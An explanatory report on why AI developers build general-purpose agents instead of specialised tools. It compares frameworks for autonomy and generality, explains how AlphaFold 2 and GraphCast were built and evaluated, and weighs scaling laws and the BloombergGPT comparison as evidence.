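# Why AI developers pursue general-purpose agents rather than specialised tools

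## General agents and specialised tools: the terms and the question

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) build very different kinds of products. A weather model takes in the current state of the atmosphere and predicts what it will be hours or days later. It can do nothing else, and a forecaster or an airline decides how to act on the prediction. An office agent takes an instruction in ordinary language, such as to find out why last month's invoices do not match the ledger and correct the error. It opens the files, works out the steps, makes the changes and reports back. The same system can also draft a contract or repair a website.

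The largest AI developers are moving towards general-purpose agents. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay that argues against this course, described AI companies as shifting their focus to agents that work on their own at expert level. Yet some of the best-established benefits of AI, including better weather forecasts and predicted protein structures, came from models built for a single job. Why do the companies with the most money and talent mostly build more general systems instead?

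In this report, a specialised tool is a model trained for one defined task, whose output a person then uses. A general-purpose model is a single trained model that people can use for many unrelated tasks without rebuilding it for each. An agent is an AI system that receives a goal, chooses its own steps and carries them out. A general agent is a general-purpose model that works as an agent. Some people use "agent" more loosely, and *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) proposes a minimum threshold for what counts as one, with a spectrum above it.

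### Breadth and independence

The phrase "general agentic AI" combines two properties that can vary independently: how many kinds of task a system can do, and how far it acts without a person directing it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade the two on separate scales from 0 to 5. A generality of 1 means mastery of a single task, such as one game, and 5 means the whole range of human cognitive work. An autonomy of 0 means the system can act only as its user dictates, and 5 means it needs no oversight. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework also grades autonomy separately from both the breadth and the quality of a system's performance, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026).

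All four combinations exist.

| | A person acts on the output | The system acts |
|---|---|---|
| **One task, or one family of tasks** | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | A self-driving car |
| **Many unrelated tasks** | A chat model without tools | A coding agent |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give Waymo's driverless car a 4 for autonomy and a 2 for generality. They give ChatGPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, a 2 and a 3. The car acts far more independently than the chat model but can only drive. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, gets a 3 on both scales when it has tools such as control of a web browser. These grades are two researchers' judgments about models that are now old, and Claude also reasoned better than ChatGPT-3.5, so tools do not explain the whole difference in autonomy. But the general point, that tools let a language model act more independently,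 does not depend on the grades. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) gives the example of investing, where a language model can explain a trading strategy and an agent can place the trades. It also attributes an agent's autonomy to how people configure it, and cites Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can carry out many steps after one prompt.

Independence has several components. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) treat agency as a matter of degree and name four characteristics that make a system more agentic, especially in combination. These are underspecification (the system can reach a goal without being told how), directness of impact (no person stands between the system's action and the world), goal-directedness, and long-term planning, in which later decisions depend on earlier ones. In their example, a scholar using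 a search engine for a literature review types the queries, picks and reads the papers, and writes the review, while a more agentic system needs only the topic. By this account, a factory robot that runs all day without an operator is autonomous but not an agent, because it repeats a fixed routine with a fixed effect.

If a system can have either property without the other, developers who pursue general agents are making two choices, and a good explanation of one may not explain the other. Wanting to sell a single product to every industry is a reason for breadth, but it doesn't explain why the product should place trades itself instead of recommending them. A developer who wants to save labour has a reason to build a system that acts, but that system can be as narrow as a driverless car.

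The order of events also suggests that making models general and making them agents were two separate choices. General-purpose models reached the public first as assistants that mostly gave answers and left the rest to the user. In an older debate, an AI that only advises, whether broad or narrow, is called a "tool AI". Aguirre thinks developers stopped there partly by design, but largely because the models were not competent enough to be trusted with complicated actions. If a system gets each step right 97 per cent of the time, it completes a twenty-step task correctly only a little over half the time (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54). A model that is useful for chat at that error rate would therefore be a liability as an agent.

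Chan and colleagues warn of "emergent agency". A developer who only wants a more capable model may get one that is also better at planning and pursuing goals, because those abilities can arrive with general improvement. To that extent, breadth and independence are not wholly separate choices, though somebody still has to decide to connect the model to a bank account or a code repository.

Developers' goal is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Aguirre reads the letters as autonomy, generality and intelligence, the last meaning competence at cognitive tasks, and reserves "full" AGI for a system that combines all three at or above the level of top human experts. OpenAI defines it as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", which also requires autonomy but measures ability by economic value. Science News' *As AI advances, the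 meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* traces how the meaning narrowed as robotics lagged behind computing, from any task a person can do, including making coffee, to tasks done at a computer, and then to the economically valuable ones among those. Some critics in that article regard AGI as little more than a marketing term. Readers therefore learn rather little about what a company is building when it announces that it is building AGI.

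### How developers train each kind

Nearly all the systems discussed here are neural networks. A neural network is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusts little by little until the network's output scores well. The systems differ mainly in their training data and in how their output is scored.

A large language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a passage of text. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the token that actually comes next had probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is high and large when *p* is low. The training program changes the weights to reduce the penalty, and repeats this across a large part of all the good writing that exists. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that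 this objective has stayed the same from one generation of models to the next. Aguirre argues that a network can predict this text well only by acquiring some ability at each of the countless tasks that produced it, such as writing proofs, recipes and computer programs. This is a reply to people who call language models narrow because predicting the next token sounds like a narrow task.

A model trained to predict documents does not necessarily do what a user wants, so developers train it further with reinforcement learning. The model produces whole answers or sequences of actions, and each receives a numerical reward. Training makes high-reward outputs more likely, with the aim of maximising the expected reward. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) describes two sources for the reward. One is a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. The other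 is a fixed rule that compares the output with a reference answer, which suits subjects such as mathematics, where answers are either right or wrong.

To act, the model also needs a way to interact with the world. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness, which is ordinary computer code that wraps around the model. The harness writes the prompts, runs the tools that the model calls for, keeps track of what has happened, and repeats a loop in which the model reasons about the next step, the harness carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as an observation. Adding a harness to a model can be enough to make a crude agent. AutoGPT, a 2023 program that Chan and colleagues cite, did little more than string together calls to OpenAI's GPT-4 to pursue a goal on the user's computer.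 Reinforcement learning can then reward the sequences of steps that end well.

A specialised model comes from the same kind of training on different data. Developers score a protein model by comparing the shapes it predicts with shapes measured in laboratories, and a weather model by comparing its forecasts with the weather that followed. Such a model learns nothing about contracts or code, and its developers must train it again for a new task. Aguirre claims that for nearly any discrete, well-defined task, developers could probably construct a score and train a narrow system to beat people at it. If he is right, developers could have built specialised tools for a great deal of useful work, but for much of it they did not. His claim is limited to well-defined tasks, however, and a job such as sorting out the invoices has no obvious score.

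### Five possible causes and how to tell them apart

Chan and colleagues give several reasons to expect more agentic systems: economic and military advantage, scientific curiosity and prestige, weak regulation, and the emergent agency described above. Weak regulation allows developers to build such systems but does not explain why they choose to. For companies, the other possible reasons are customer demand, technical necessity, investor expectations, a research ideal and rivalry.

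The argument from demand is that people will pay to be spared effort. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) gives this as the reason that advanced systems are especially valuable for general problem-solving, and Chan and colleagues add that a system which needs less human intervention does a task more cheaply. A stronger claim is that general agents are technically necessary because narrow or passive systems cannot perform as well. Chan and colleagues point out that a system free to choose its own method can search a larger space of solutions, and they mention a baffling move that helped AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, beat the champion Lee Sedol. But AlphaGo played only Go, so the example supports letting a system choose its own method, not making it more general.

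Investors might prefer general agents because the potential market is much larger than the market for any single tool. Researchers might prefer them because they always wanted to build general intelligence; Aguirre says that narrow AI was never the field's true goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that competition between laboratories and between countries also selects for more agentic and autonomous systems.

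Each of these causes, if it were the main one, should have left different traces.

| Main cause | Timing | Spending | Who moves first | If it were absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer demand | General agents follow sales of simpler products | Tracks revenue and goes where customers pay | Firms closest to paying users | Developers sell a range of specialised tools, or leave action to people |
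| Technical necessity | The turn follows experiments in which broad or acting systems win | Goes into shared training that improves many tasks at once | Whoever gets the result, universities included | Specialised models stay ahead, and developers keep building them |
| Investor expectations | The aim appears, or widens, after the money | Runs ahead of revenue and jumps after funding rounds | Firms that live on outside capital | Firms choose narrower products with earlier profits |
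| Research ideal | The aim comes before both customers and money | Continues through years without a product | Founders who already held the ideal | The same money buys a portfolio of specialised tools |
| Rivalry | Firms change course soon after a competitor does | Follows competitors' budgets more than the firm's own sales | No prediction, since rivals need someone to follow | Slower releases and more variety among developers |

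The investor row shows how such a test works and what its limits are. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) connects the pursuit of AGI with the $10 billion partnership that Microsoft announced with OpenAI in January 2023 and the round of up to $40 billion that OpenAI raised in April 2025. According to Aguirre, the founders of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI set out to build AGI from the start. The aim is older than those two investments, which is evidence against the idea that they created it. Investors could still have had an influence, because founders can pick an aim that they expect to attract money, and investors can decide which aims survive. If many groups start with different ambitions and capital flows to whichever promises most, the groups that succeed will be sincere about their ambition, even though it prevailed because of the money.

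The last column is the hardest to check because history can't be rerun. The nearest substitute is to look at a field or company where one cause was weak and others were strong, which is why weather and protein models make a useful comparison.

Developers' stated motives are weak evidence of why they pursue general-purpose agents, mainly because the same statement can fit many motives. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), by researchers at Google, says that AGI could speed up scientific discovery, raise productivity and help with pressing problems. A company driven by customers, investors or an ideal could say the same, and so could a company that makes protein models. As Aguirre observes, such goals leave open whether they need AGI or just AI. Companies also speak to particular audiences, including recruits, regulators and shareholders. Aguirre says that in private they are frank about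 wanting to replace workers outright, but he is campaigning against them, and his evidence is his own conversations, which nobody else can check. Outsiders' guesses about hidden motives are no better supported. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) suggests that OpenAI's early investors may have recognised some of the consequences of this kind of AI and that this awareness influenced their commitment, but it labels the idea speculative. Dates, budgets and the order in which firms acted are harder to misrepresent.

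Even those become hard to interpret after a while, because the causes reinforce one another. Aguirre describes a loop in which success in AI brings investment, talent and competition, which bring further success. A laboratory with an ideal builds a model and finds customers, investors see the revenue and provide capital, and a competitor, alarmed by the new funding, builds the same thing. A developer inside that loop has customers, investors and rivals at the same time, so almost anything it does will match several rows of the table. We can learn more from the choices it made before the loop formed, when one or two of the causes were still missing.

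## How weather and protein models work and what made them possible

Google DeepMind built both AlphaFold 2, its protein model, and GraphCast, which predicts the weather up to ten days ahead. Each beat methods that specialists had refined for decades, and each needed very little computing power to train by the standards of today's language models. But DeepMind started with decades of correct answers that other people had already collected, which is much of the reason developers don't build hundreds of such tools.

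### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which come in about twenty common kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does in the body. Scientists can easily read the order of the amino acids from the genetic code, but finding the shape takes laboratory work. Kohli (2026), the head of Google DeepMind's science programme, writes in the essay *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* that doing this for a single protein can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

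To use AlphaFold 2, a biologist enters a protein's sequence of amino acids. As *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) explains, standard search programs then look through large databases for similar sequences from other organisms and line them up one under another. This alignment gives indirect evidence of the protein's shape. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one can spoil the fit unless the other changes too, so the two positions tend to change together as the protein evolves. Positions that vary together are therefore probably close in space, even if they are far apart along the chain. The programs also look for related proteins whose shapes are already known and pass a few of these to AlphaFold's neural network as templates.

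The network stores its intermediate results in two tables. One holds the aligned sequences, and the other holds information about the relative position of every pair of amino acids in the protein. The tables pass through 48 blocks of processing, each of which updates both tables and carries information between them. The pair entries have to describe a shape that can exist in three dimensions, so if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C. The designers therefore made the network update pairs in groups of three, using the entries for two sides of a triangle to update the entry for the third.

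A final stage turns the tables into a structure. It treats each amino acid as a separate, rigid piece, starts all the pieces at the same point, and then moves and rotates them into position. The whole network runs four times, and each run after the first starts from the previous result.

The output gives the position of every atom except the hydrogens, with a confidence score for each amino acid. The score, called pLDDT, runs from 0 to 100 and estimates how closely the predicted distances around that amino acid match the real ones. Jumper and colleagues compared it with the measured accuracy of predictions for 10,795 protein chains and found a correlation of 0.76, which is high enough to help a biologist decide which parts of a prediction to rely on.

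DeepMind trained the network on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive to which laboratories submit the structures they have measured. By 2021 the archive covered around 100,000 different proteins. During training, the network predicts a structure that scientists already know. The training program lines up the prediction with the real structure at one amino acid, measures how far each atom is from where it should be, and repeats this for the other amino acids. The main penalty is the average of these distances, with very large errors capped.

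The team also supplemented the archive with predicted structures. They used an initial trained network to predict structures for about 356,000 sequences whose shapes nobody had measured, and kept the confident predictions. They then trained a new network from scratch, taking three quarters of the examples from these predictions and one quarter from the archive. This made the final network considerably more accurate.

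### The blind test and what came after it

Protein researchers had an agreed way to judge such a system. *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* describes CASP, a contest that has run since 1994. Teams predict protein shapes from sequences while other groups determine the shapes in the laboratory, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the laboratory results. No team can tune its method to the answers because nobody has published them yet.

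At the CASP14 contest in 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted protein backbones with a median error of 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 across.) The measure ignores the worst-fitting 5 per cent of each protein, so it somewhat understates every team's error. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* reports a similar gap in CASP's own summed score, with 244.0 for AlphaFold 2 and 92.1 for the second team. Jumper and colleagues then tested the network on 3,144 newer chains that had no close relative in the training data. The median error was 1.46 ångströms, larger than in the contest but still about the width of an atom.

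AlphaFold 2's accuracy falls sharply when its search finds fewer than about 30 related sequences, because they provide too little evolutionary information. It also does badly on proteins whose shape depends mainly on contact with other kinds of protein.

Where AlphaFold works, it is fast, taking about a minute on one graphics chip to predict the structure of a protein of 384 amino acids. Decades of experiments had covered only 17 per cent of the amino acids in human proteins when Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, applied AlphaFold to nearly all human proteins. A free database now holds predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Kohli says that more than three million scientists have used it, but this is the developer's own figure and counts users, not discoveries.

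Later models address related problems. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, which include many drugs. AlphaMissense predicts whether a change to a single amino acid is likely to cause disease. RFdiffusion, from David Baker's laboratory, works in reverse, proposing new proteins with a desired shape. These models share ideas and sometimes components, but researchers had to build and train each one for its own task. How proteins move and what they do are still open problems.

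### How GraphCast predicts the weather

A conventional forecast comes from a supercomputer that solves the physical equations for air, heat and moisture. GraphCast learned to forecast from past weather instead (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez et al., *GraphCast*, 2022).

It starts from two snapshots of the whole atmosphere, one for the present and one for six hours earlier. Each snapshot is a grid with points about 28 kilometres apart at the equator, or just over a million points in all. Every point has 227 values, such as temperature, wind and humidity at 37 levels of the atmosphere. The network transfers this information to a coarser mesh of 40,962 points with both short and long connections, so that events can influence the weather nearby and on the other side of an ocean. After 16 rounds of exchange along those connections, it returns to the original grid and gives the change expected over the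 next six hours. If *X*(*t*) is the atmosphere at time *t*, the step is

*X*(*t* + 6 h) = *X*(*t*) + *f*(*X*(*t*), *X*(*t* − 6 h)),

where *f* is the trained network. The prediction then goes back in as the newest snapshot, and forty such steps make a ten-day forecast.

Small errors in early steps can grow in later ones. Lam and colleagues therefore trained the network on chains of its own predictions, increasing the length from one step to twelve, which cover three days. Training minimised the average squared difference between these predictions and the actual weather.

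GraphCast learned from ERA5, a record of past weather made by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Weather stations, balloons and satellites leave most of the atmosphere unmeasured at any given moment. To fill the gaps, ECMWF ran a physics-based model over decades of old observations and adjusted it to fit them, which produced a complete estimate for every hour. GraphCast trained on the years 1979 to 2017, or roughly 57,000 snapshots six hours apart. Its training data are thus partly the output of a physics-based model, as is the snapshot from which each new forecast starts. Lam and colleagues say their method should not be regarded as a replacement for conventional forecasting.

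GraphCast's developers compared it with HRES, ECMWF's best single forecast, on 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time, using data from years GraphCast had not trained on. GraphCast was more accurate on 90.3 per cent of them. Most of the combinations on which HRES did better were in the stratosphere, far above the weather that people feel. HRES was also better at predicting extreme heat twelve hours ahead.

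A ten-day GraphCast forecast takes less than a minute on a single Google chip, while HRES takes about an hour on a supercomputer. This comparison overstates GraphCast's advantage, because HRES produces a much more detailed forecast and the minute leaves out the work of preparing the starting snapshot. But anyone who already has the snapshot can run an extra forecast with very little computing.

The squared-error penalty makes GraphCast's forecasts blurrier the further ahead they extend. Suppose a storm with 100-knot winds is equally likely to hit either of two towns. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 50 knots in both, although that outcome is impossible. A blurred forecast can therefore put a storm in about the right place but show it as much too weak.

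Google's later models address several of these limits. *WeatherNext 3* produces hourly forecasts, predicts surface weather on a grid of about 11 kilometres, and takes in recent satellite data directly. Google also trained it against readings from weather stations, which makes it less dependent on the physics-based estimates. Google released it in September 2026 and uses it in Search, Maps and its Gemini assistant, according to the company's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026).

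### The record on hurricanes

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) publishes a yearly comparison of its own forecasts with those of the models it consults. It measures skill as

skill (%) = 100 × (*e*_b − *e*_f) / *e*_b,

where *e*_f is the error of the forecast and *e*_b is the error of a simple baseline. For a storm's track, the baseline knows only how past storms behaved and how this one is moving. A forecast with zero skill is no better than that.

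The 2025 *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) covers the first season in which the centre used AI models operationally. In the Atlantic, Google's model predicted storm tracks slightly better than the official forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead. In the eastern Pacific, it beat the official forecasts and every blend of models from 48 to 120 hours ahead. Its forecasts of intensity (wind strength) were less impressive. In the Atlantic, the official intensity forecasts beat every model at 12 and 96 hours and were about level with Google's at other lead times. In the eastern Pacific, physics-based hurricane models overtook Google's at longer range.

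Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), from a Florida television station, says that Google's model "ran circles around" all others in 2025. That is about right for tracks in the eastern Pacific but too strong for the Atlantic, where ECMWF's physics-based model came close in four- and five-day forecasts. Still, Fortune (2025) reported that meteorologists considered it a breakthrough that one model could predict both track and strength.

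Google's lead on tracks grew in 2026. In Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), figures up to 6 September from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the NHC, show Google's model beating the centre's five-day track forecasts by as much as 30 per cent. On intensity it only matched the centre, and HCCA, a blend of models that corrects for their known biases, did better than both. The Atlantic contributed little to these figures. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counts just one Atlantic hurricane all year, Isaias, in October. The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that Google's model indicated a full week beforehand that Isaias could form. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, calls the forecast another huge win for Google, but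 he is also Local 10's hurricane specialist, so the praise in both articles comes from the same person.

Google DeepMind announced in August that its model can give an extra day of warning and that it was making the model open source (*WeatherNext*, 2026). According to The Straits Times, the model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

In 2025, ECMWF's AI weather model, AIFS, predicted hurricane tracks better than the centre's own physics-based model but had essentially no skill at predicting intensity, Local 10 reports. AI weather models persistently underestimate the strength of cyclones, according to *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026). In August 2026, ECMWF introduced the correction that paper describes. It cut the intensity error to about a third in tests on the 2025 season,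 but so far ECMWF applies it only to the single forecast, not to the sets of many forecasts that hurricane specialists prefer.

The NHC also uses AI models from the US National Weather Service. Because DeepMind published GraphCast's code and weights, public agencies could adapt it instead of building a model from scratch. NOAA, the weather service's parent agency, has run it with input from its Global Forecast System. *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis* (2024) describes adapting it to Canadian data.

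### Training costs

Jumper and colleagues trained an AlphaFold 2 network in about eleven days on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips. Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast in about four weeks on 32 of the newer TPU v4 chips. At the top speeds Google lists for these chips, training took at most about 7.5 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations for AlphaFold 2 and 2 × 10²² for GraphCast. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Llama 3.1 405B, its largest language model of 2024. That is about 1,800 times as much as GraphCast and 5,000 times as much as one AlphaFold 2 network.

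These figures are rough and leave out failed experiments on all sides. The AlphaFold 2 figure also covers only one network, while the complete system has five, plus the earlier one that produced the extra training examples. Multiplying that figure by six still leaves a gap of more than 800 to one. The gap to the leading language models of late 2026 is probably wider, though their developers rarely publish comparable figures.

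A company that can afford to train a frontier language model could therefore afford the computing for hundreds of GraphCasts, so the price of computing cannot be what stops it from building that many specialised models. Finding enough skilled people is harder. Kohli describes several years of close work between AI researchers and structural biologists on AlphaFold, and little of what they learned about proteins would help with weather forecasting.

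### The conditions for building a specialised tool

Kohli says that protein folding had "all the right ingredients" for AI: a vast number of possible structures, a clear and measurable goal, and plenty of training data. Weather forecasting had them too. Both fields also had an easy way to check new predictions against reality. Predicting whether a drug will work in patients matters at least as much but meets these conditions poorly.

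| | Protein shape | Weather | Whether a drug works in patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed target** | The positions of the atoms | The state of the atmosphere at a given hour | Varies with the dose, the patients and the treatment used for comparison |
| **Large public dataset** | About 100,000 measured proteins | Decades of hourly estimates for the whole globe | Far fewer trials, with many of the detailed records in private hands |
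| **Agreed score** | Distance from the measured structure | Error in temperature, wind or storm track | Survival for one disease, pain or a blood test for another |
| **Cheap check** | Structures that laboratories are already measuring | Waiting a few days | A new trial, which can take years |

The dataset was the most expensive of these, and DeepMind did not have to pay for it. At Kohli's figure of hundreds of thousands of dollars per structure, 100,000 structures would have cost well over $10 billion. Governments and charities paid for most of that work through research grants, and ECMWF's member states fund its archive. Rothman (2023) also points out in *Starting at Go* that AlphaFold depended on decades of experiments. A company that had to fund the Protein Data Bank itself would have needed a very good business reason to start.

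Drug trials also produce less useful data than the weather archive, which covers calm days as well as storms. Companies run trials only on drugs that already look promising, so the results provide little information about the vast majority of molecules. A model trained on them would have few examples and would misrepresent the other molecules, even with a better network.

However, a narrower question about drugs can meet the conditions. Kohli recounts how Regina Barzilay's team at MIT used a neural network to search a digital library of molecules for new antibiotics. It picked out a compound that researchers had once studied as a diabetes treatment, and the compound proved potent against drug-resistant bacteria. A laboratory can quickly test whether a molecule kills bacteria in a dish and repeat the same test for thousands of molecules. It still takes a trial to find out whether the molecule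 cures an infected person without harming them.

The success of weather and protein models does not prove that every condition behind it is essential, and the public dataset looks the most replaceable. GNoME, a Google DeepMind model that predicts which crystals are stable, trained on about 20,000 materials known from experiments and 28,000 from conventional computer calculations. Physicists know the laws that determine whether a crystal is stable, so computers can calculate correct answers, given enough computing power. Go programs can also generate their own games, because the rules determine who wins. Computers cannot generate drug trial data this way, because nobody has equations or rules for calculating a trial's outcome.

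This limits Aguirre's claim that narrow systems could beat people at nearly any well-defined task, because a score is of little use without thousands of examples to apply it to. For the invoice job, the examples are in private files, and two accountants may disagree about the right correction. A general-purpose model can at least attempt the job without a dataset made for it. That is a technical reason to prefer general-purpose models for such work. It does not apply to problems that meet the conditions, and it is not a reason to let the system make the corrections itself.

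### The work that specialised tools leave to people

Officials, not weather models, decide whether to evacuate a city. Before Hurricane Lowell brushed Hawaii in September 2026, Google's model had the smallest track errors overall, but its successive forecasts jumped about. The official forecast moved steadily eastward and, in Franklin's view, settled on the right track sooner. According to Local 10, the NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency, because officials find it hard to plan around a forecast that changes every six hours. Dan Brown, the centre's operations chief, told AFP, whose report the Straits Times published, that specialists also judge which models suit a particular storm and use live aircraft and satellite data to work out its current structure. WeatherNext 3 now takes in some satellite data too, so specialists may have less of this work to do.

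AlphaFold leaves more work to be done, because predicting a protein's shape is an early step in developing a drug. Researchers have to decide which protein matters in a disease and whether blocking it would help. Chemists must then make a molecule that fits the protein, and laboratories must test whether the molecule is toxic. Trials in patients follow, and then a regulator decides whether to approve the drug. AlphaFold 3 can help with the fit between molecule and protein, but even Isomorphic Labs, which Google's parent company set up to design drugs with such models, has to go through the remaining steps.

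These models do not run experiments either. GNoME proposed 380,000 materials that it predicted to be stable, but Kohli acknowledges that people still have to make and test the promising ones. People also chose protein folding as the problem for AlphaFold to solve. Kohli's team looks for what he calls "root node" problems, whose solutions would make many other discoveries possible, and builds a tool for each. His essay ends by looking ahead to agents that generate their own hypotheses and so take over part of the work of choosing which questions to ask.

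## Whether one general model beats many specialised ones

A general-purpose model can attempt a job for which nobody has collected a dataset. That alone doesn't make breadth technically necessary, because a developer could build specialised tools wherever data exist and use general models for the rest. For breadth to be necessary, general models would also have to beat specialised ones at their own tasks. They have often done so in finance, programming and mathematics, although some of the winning models had extra training for the tasks being compared. This pattern does not seem to hold in weather forecasting and protein structure prediction.

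### Why breadth might help

The simplest argument for a general model is that its training text already covers many specialised subjects. A few thousand labelled examples can teach a model to sort news reports into categories, but they can't teach it much about militias or ceasefires. Researchers used to fill that gap by training a language model on text from their own field. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), a guide for political scientists, gives the example of ConfliBERT, a model for text about political conflict. When it was built, the best general model available was BERT, which was trained on about 3.3 billion tokens. Some later models were trained on 2 trillion tokens of web text, which includes a great deal about wars and protests, though nobody selected it for that purpose. The guide therefore advises political scientists to take the latest general model and fine-tune it,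 which means training it further on examples of their task. It adds that general models will always be insufficient for some fields.

A general model could also benefit from transfer, where training on some tasks improves performance on others. For example, a model that learns to check its steps in mathematics might write fewer faulty programs. Only experiments can show how often this happens and between which tasks.

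The best-known argument is historical. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton found the same pattern across many fields in 70 years of AI research. Researchers built their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helped at first, but progress then levelled off and a method that used more computation overtook them. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. Go followed the same course 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton attributes this pattern to the exponentially falling price of computation, which allows methods that can use more of it to keep improving.

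*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) cites Sutton for the claim that generic models have tended to overtake specialised approaches eventually. But Sutton's claim is about methods, and the two he recommends are search and learning, which can also produce specialised models. The program that beat Kasparov used a general method and could only play chess. A developer who trains one network on weather records and another on protein structures is also following Sutton's advice.

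AlphaFold 2 only partly follows Sutton's approach. It learns from data, but its designers also built in a fact about geometry by making the network update distances in triangles. On Sutton's account, a system with less built-in knowledge and more computation should eventually beat AlphaFold 2, though that system could still be specialised for proteins.

### What the scaling relation implies

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) set out formulas for how a language model's loss falls as developers add parameters (another name for weights), data or computation. The loss is the average penalty for failing to predict the next token. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic relation as

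*L*(*C*) = *L*∞ + *A* · *C*^(−α),

where *C* is the amount of computation, *L*∞ is a floor that no amount of computation can get below, and *A* and α are positive constants that researchers estimate from experiments. The same form works with model size or data in place of *C*.

The exponent α is small for language models, so each improvement takes a large increase in computation. If α is 0.05, ten times as much computation removes about 11 per cent of the loss above the floor (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89), and halving that loss takes about a million times as much (2^20). The curve is smooth, which appeals to developers because they can measure it on small models and estimate how well a much larger one will perform before paying for it.

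The formula has no term for the number of tasks a model can do. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes an experiment with a very narrow task. The researchers made a random network of 8,000 points and 50,000 links, generated random walks along the links, and trained small language-model-style networks to predict the next point in each walk. The loss followed the same kind of curve. Scaling is therefore equally available to developers of narrow and broad models.

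The argument for breadth depends on the supply of data. A common version of the relation separates the number of parameters *N* from the amount of data *D*:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *L*∞ + *A* · *N*^(−α) + *B* · *D*^(−β).

If *D* is fixed, enlarging the network does not reduce the last term. A bigger network will soon hardly help a developer with 10,000 labelled invoices, while one who trains on most of the world's text can usefully keep adding parameters for much longer. Developers who want to spend a very large budget on improving a model therefore have a reason to choose a task with a very large supply of data, and predicting text is the obvious one.

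But *D* counts data of the kind the model has to predict. A trillion more tokens of web text will lower the loss on web text. Whether they also reduce errors in reading invoices or predicting protein shapes depends on how well the learning transfers to those tasks, which the formula leaves out. The loss is also an average, so it can fall while a particular ability stays the same.

### Bloomberg's finance model

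*BloombergGPT* (2023) describes a specialised language model that Bloomberg, the financial data company, trained to test whether high-quality financial data would give better results on financial tasks. The model had about 50 billion parameters, and its 569 billion tokens of training text combined general material with a large collection of news, company filings and transcripts of earnings calls.

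A few months later, Li, Chan and colleagues compared BloombergGPT with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading general model, in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023). They used eight public datasets and took BloombergGPT's scores from Bloomberg's paper. For most tasks, they put a few solved examples in GPT-4's prompt but did no extra training. They also included small models that other researchers had trained for each task.

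| Task (score out of 100) | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the sentiment of financial news | 86 | 51 | 84 |
| Judging sentiment about a particular subject | 88 | 75 | 87 |
| Classifying headlines about commodity prices | 86 | 82 | 95 |
| Finding the names of people, places and organisations | 57 | 61 | 83 |
| Identifying how two named things are related | 47 | not tested | 56 |
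| Answering a series of questions that need calculation | 76 | 43 | 61 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks on which both were tested. The margin was widest, at 35 points, on the sentiment of financial news, and almost as wide on questions that require calculation. Li and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 was larger, so the comparison can't separate the effect of broad data from the effect of model size.

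The last column of the table shows that on half the tasks, a small model trained on the right examples beat both large models. But a small model could do much worse when its training data didn't resemble the test. The name-finding model scored 83 after training on financial agreements much like those in the test, and 17 after training on a general dataset.

Since then, developers of finance models have mostly stopped training them from scratch. *Advancing Financial Engineering with Foundation Models* (2025) describes a shift towards further training open general-purpose models on financial text. *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models* (2025) found that further training on 400 million tokens of company filings, a tiny fraction of the data Bloomberg used, improved two small models' predictions of such text and left their performance on general text unchanged.

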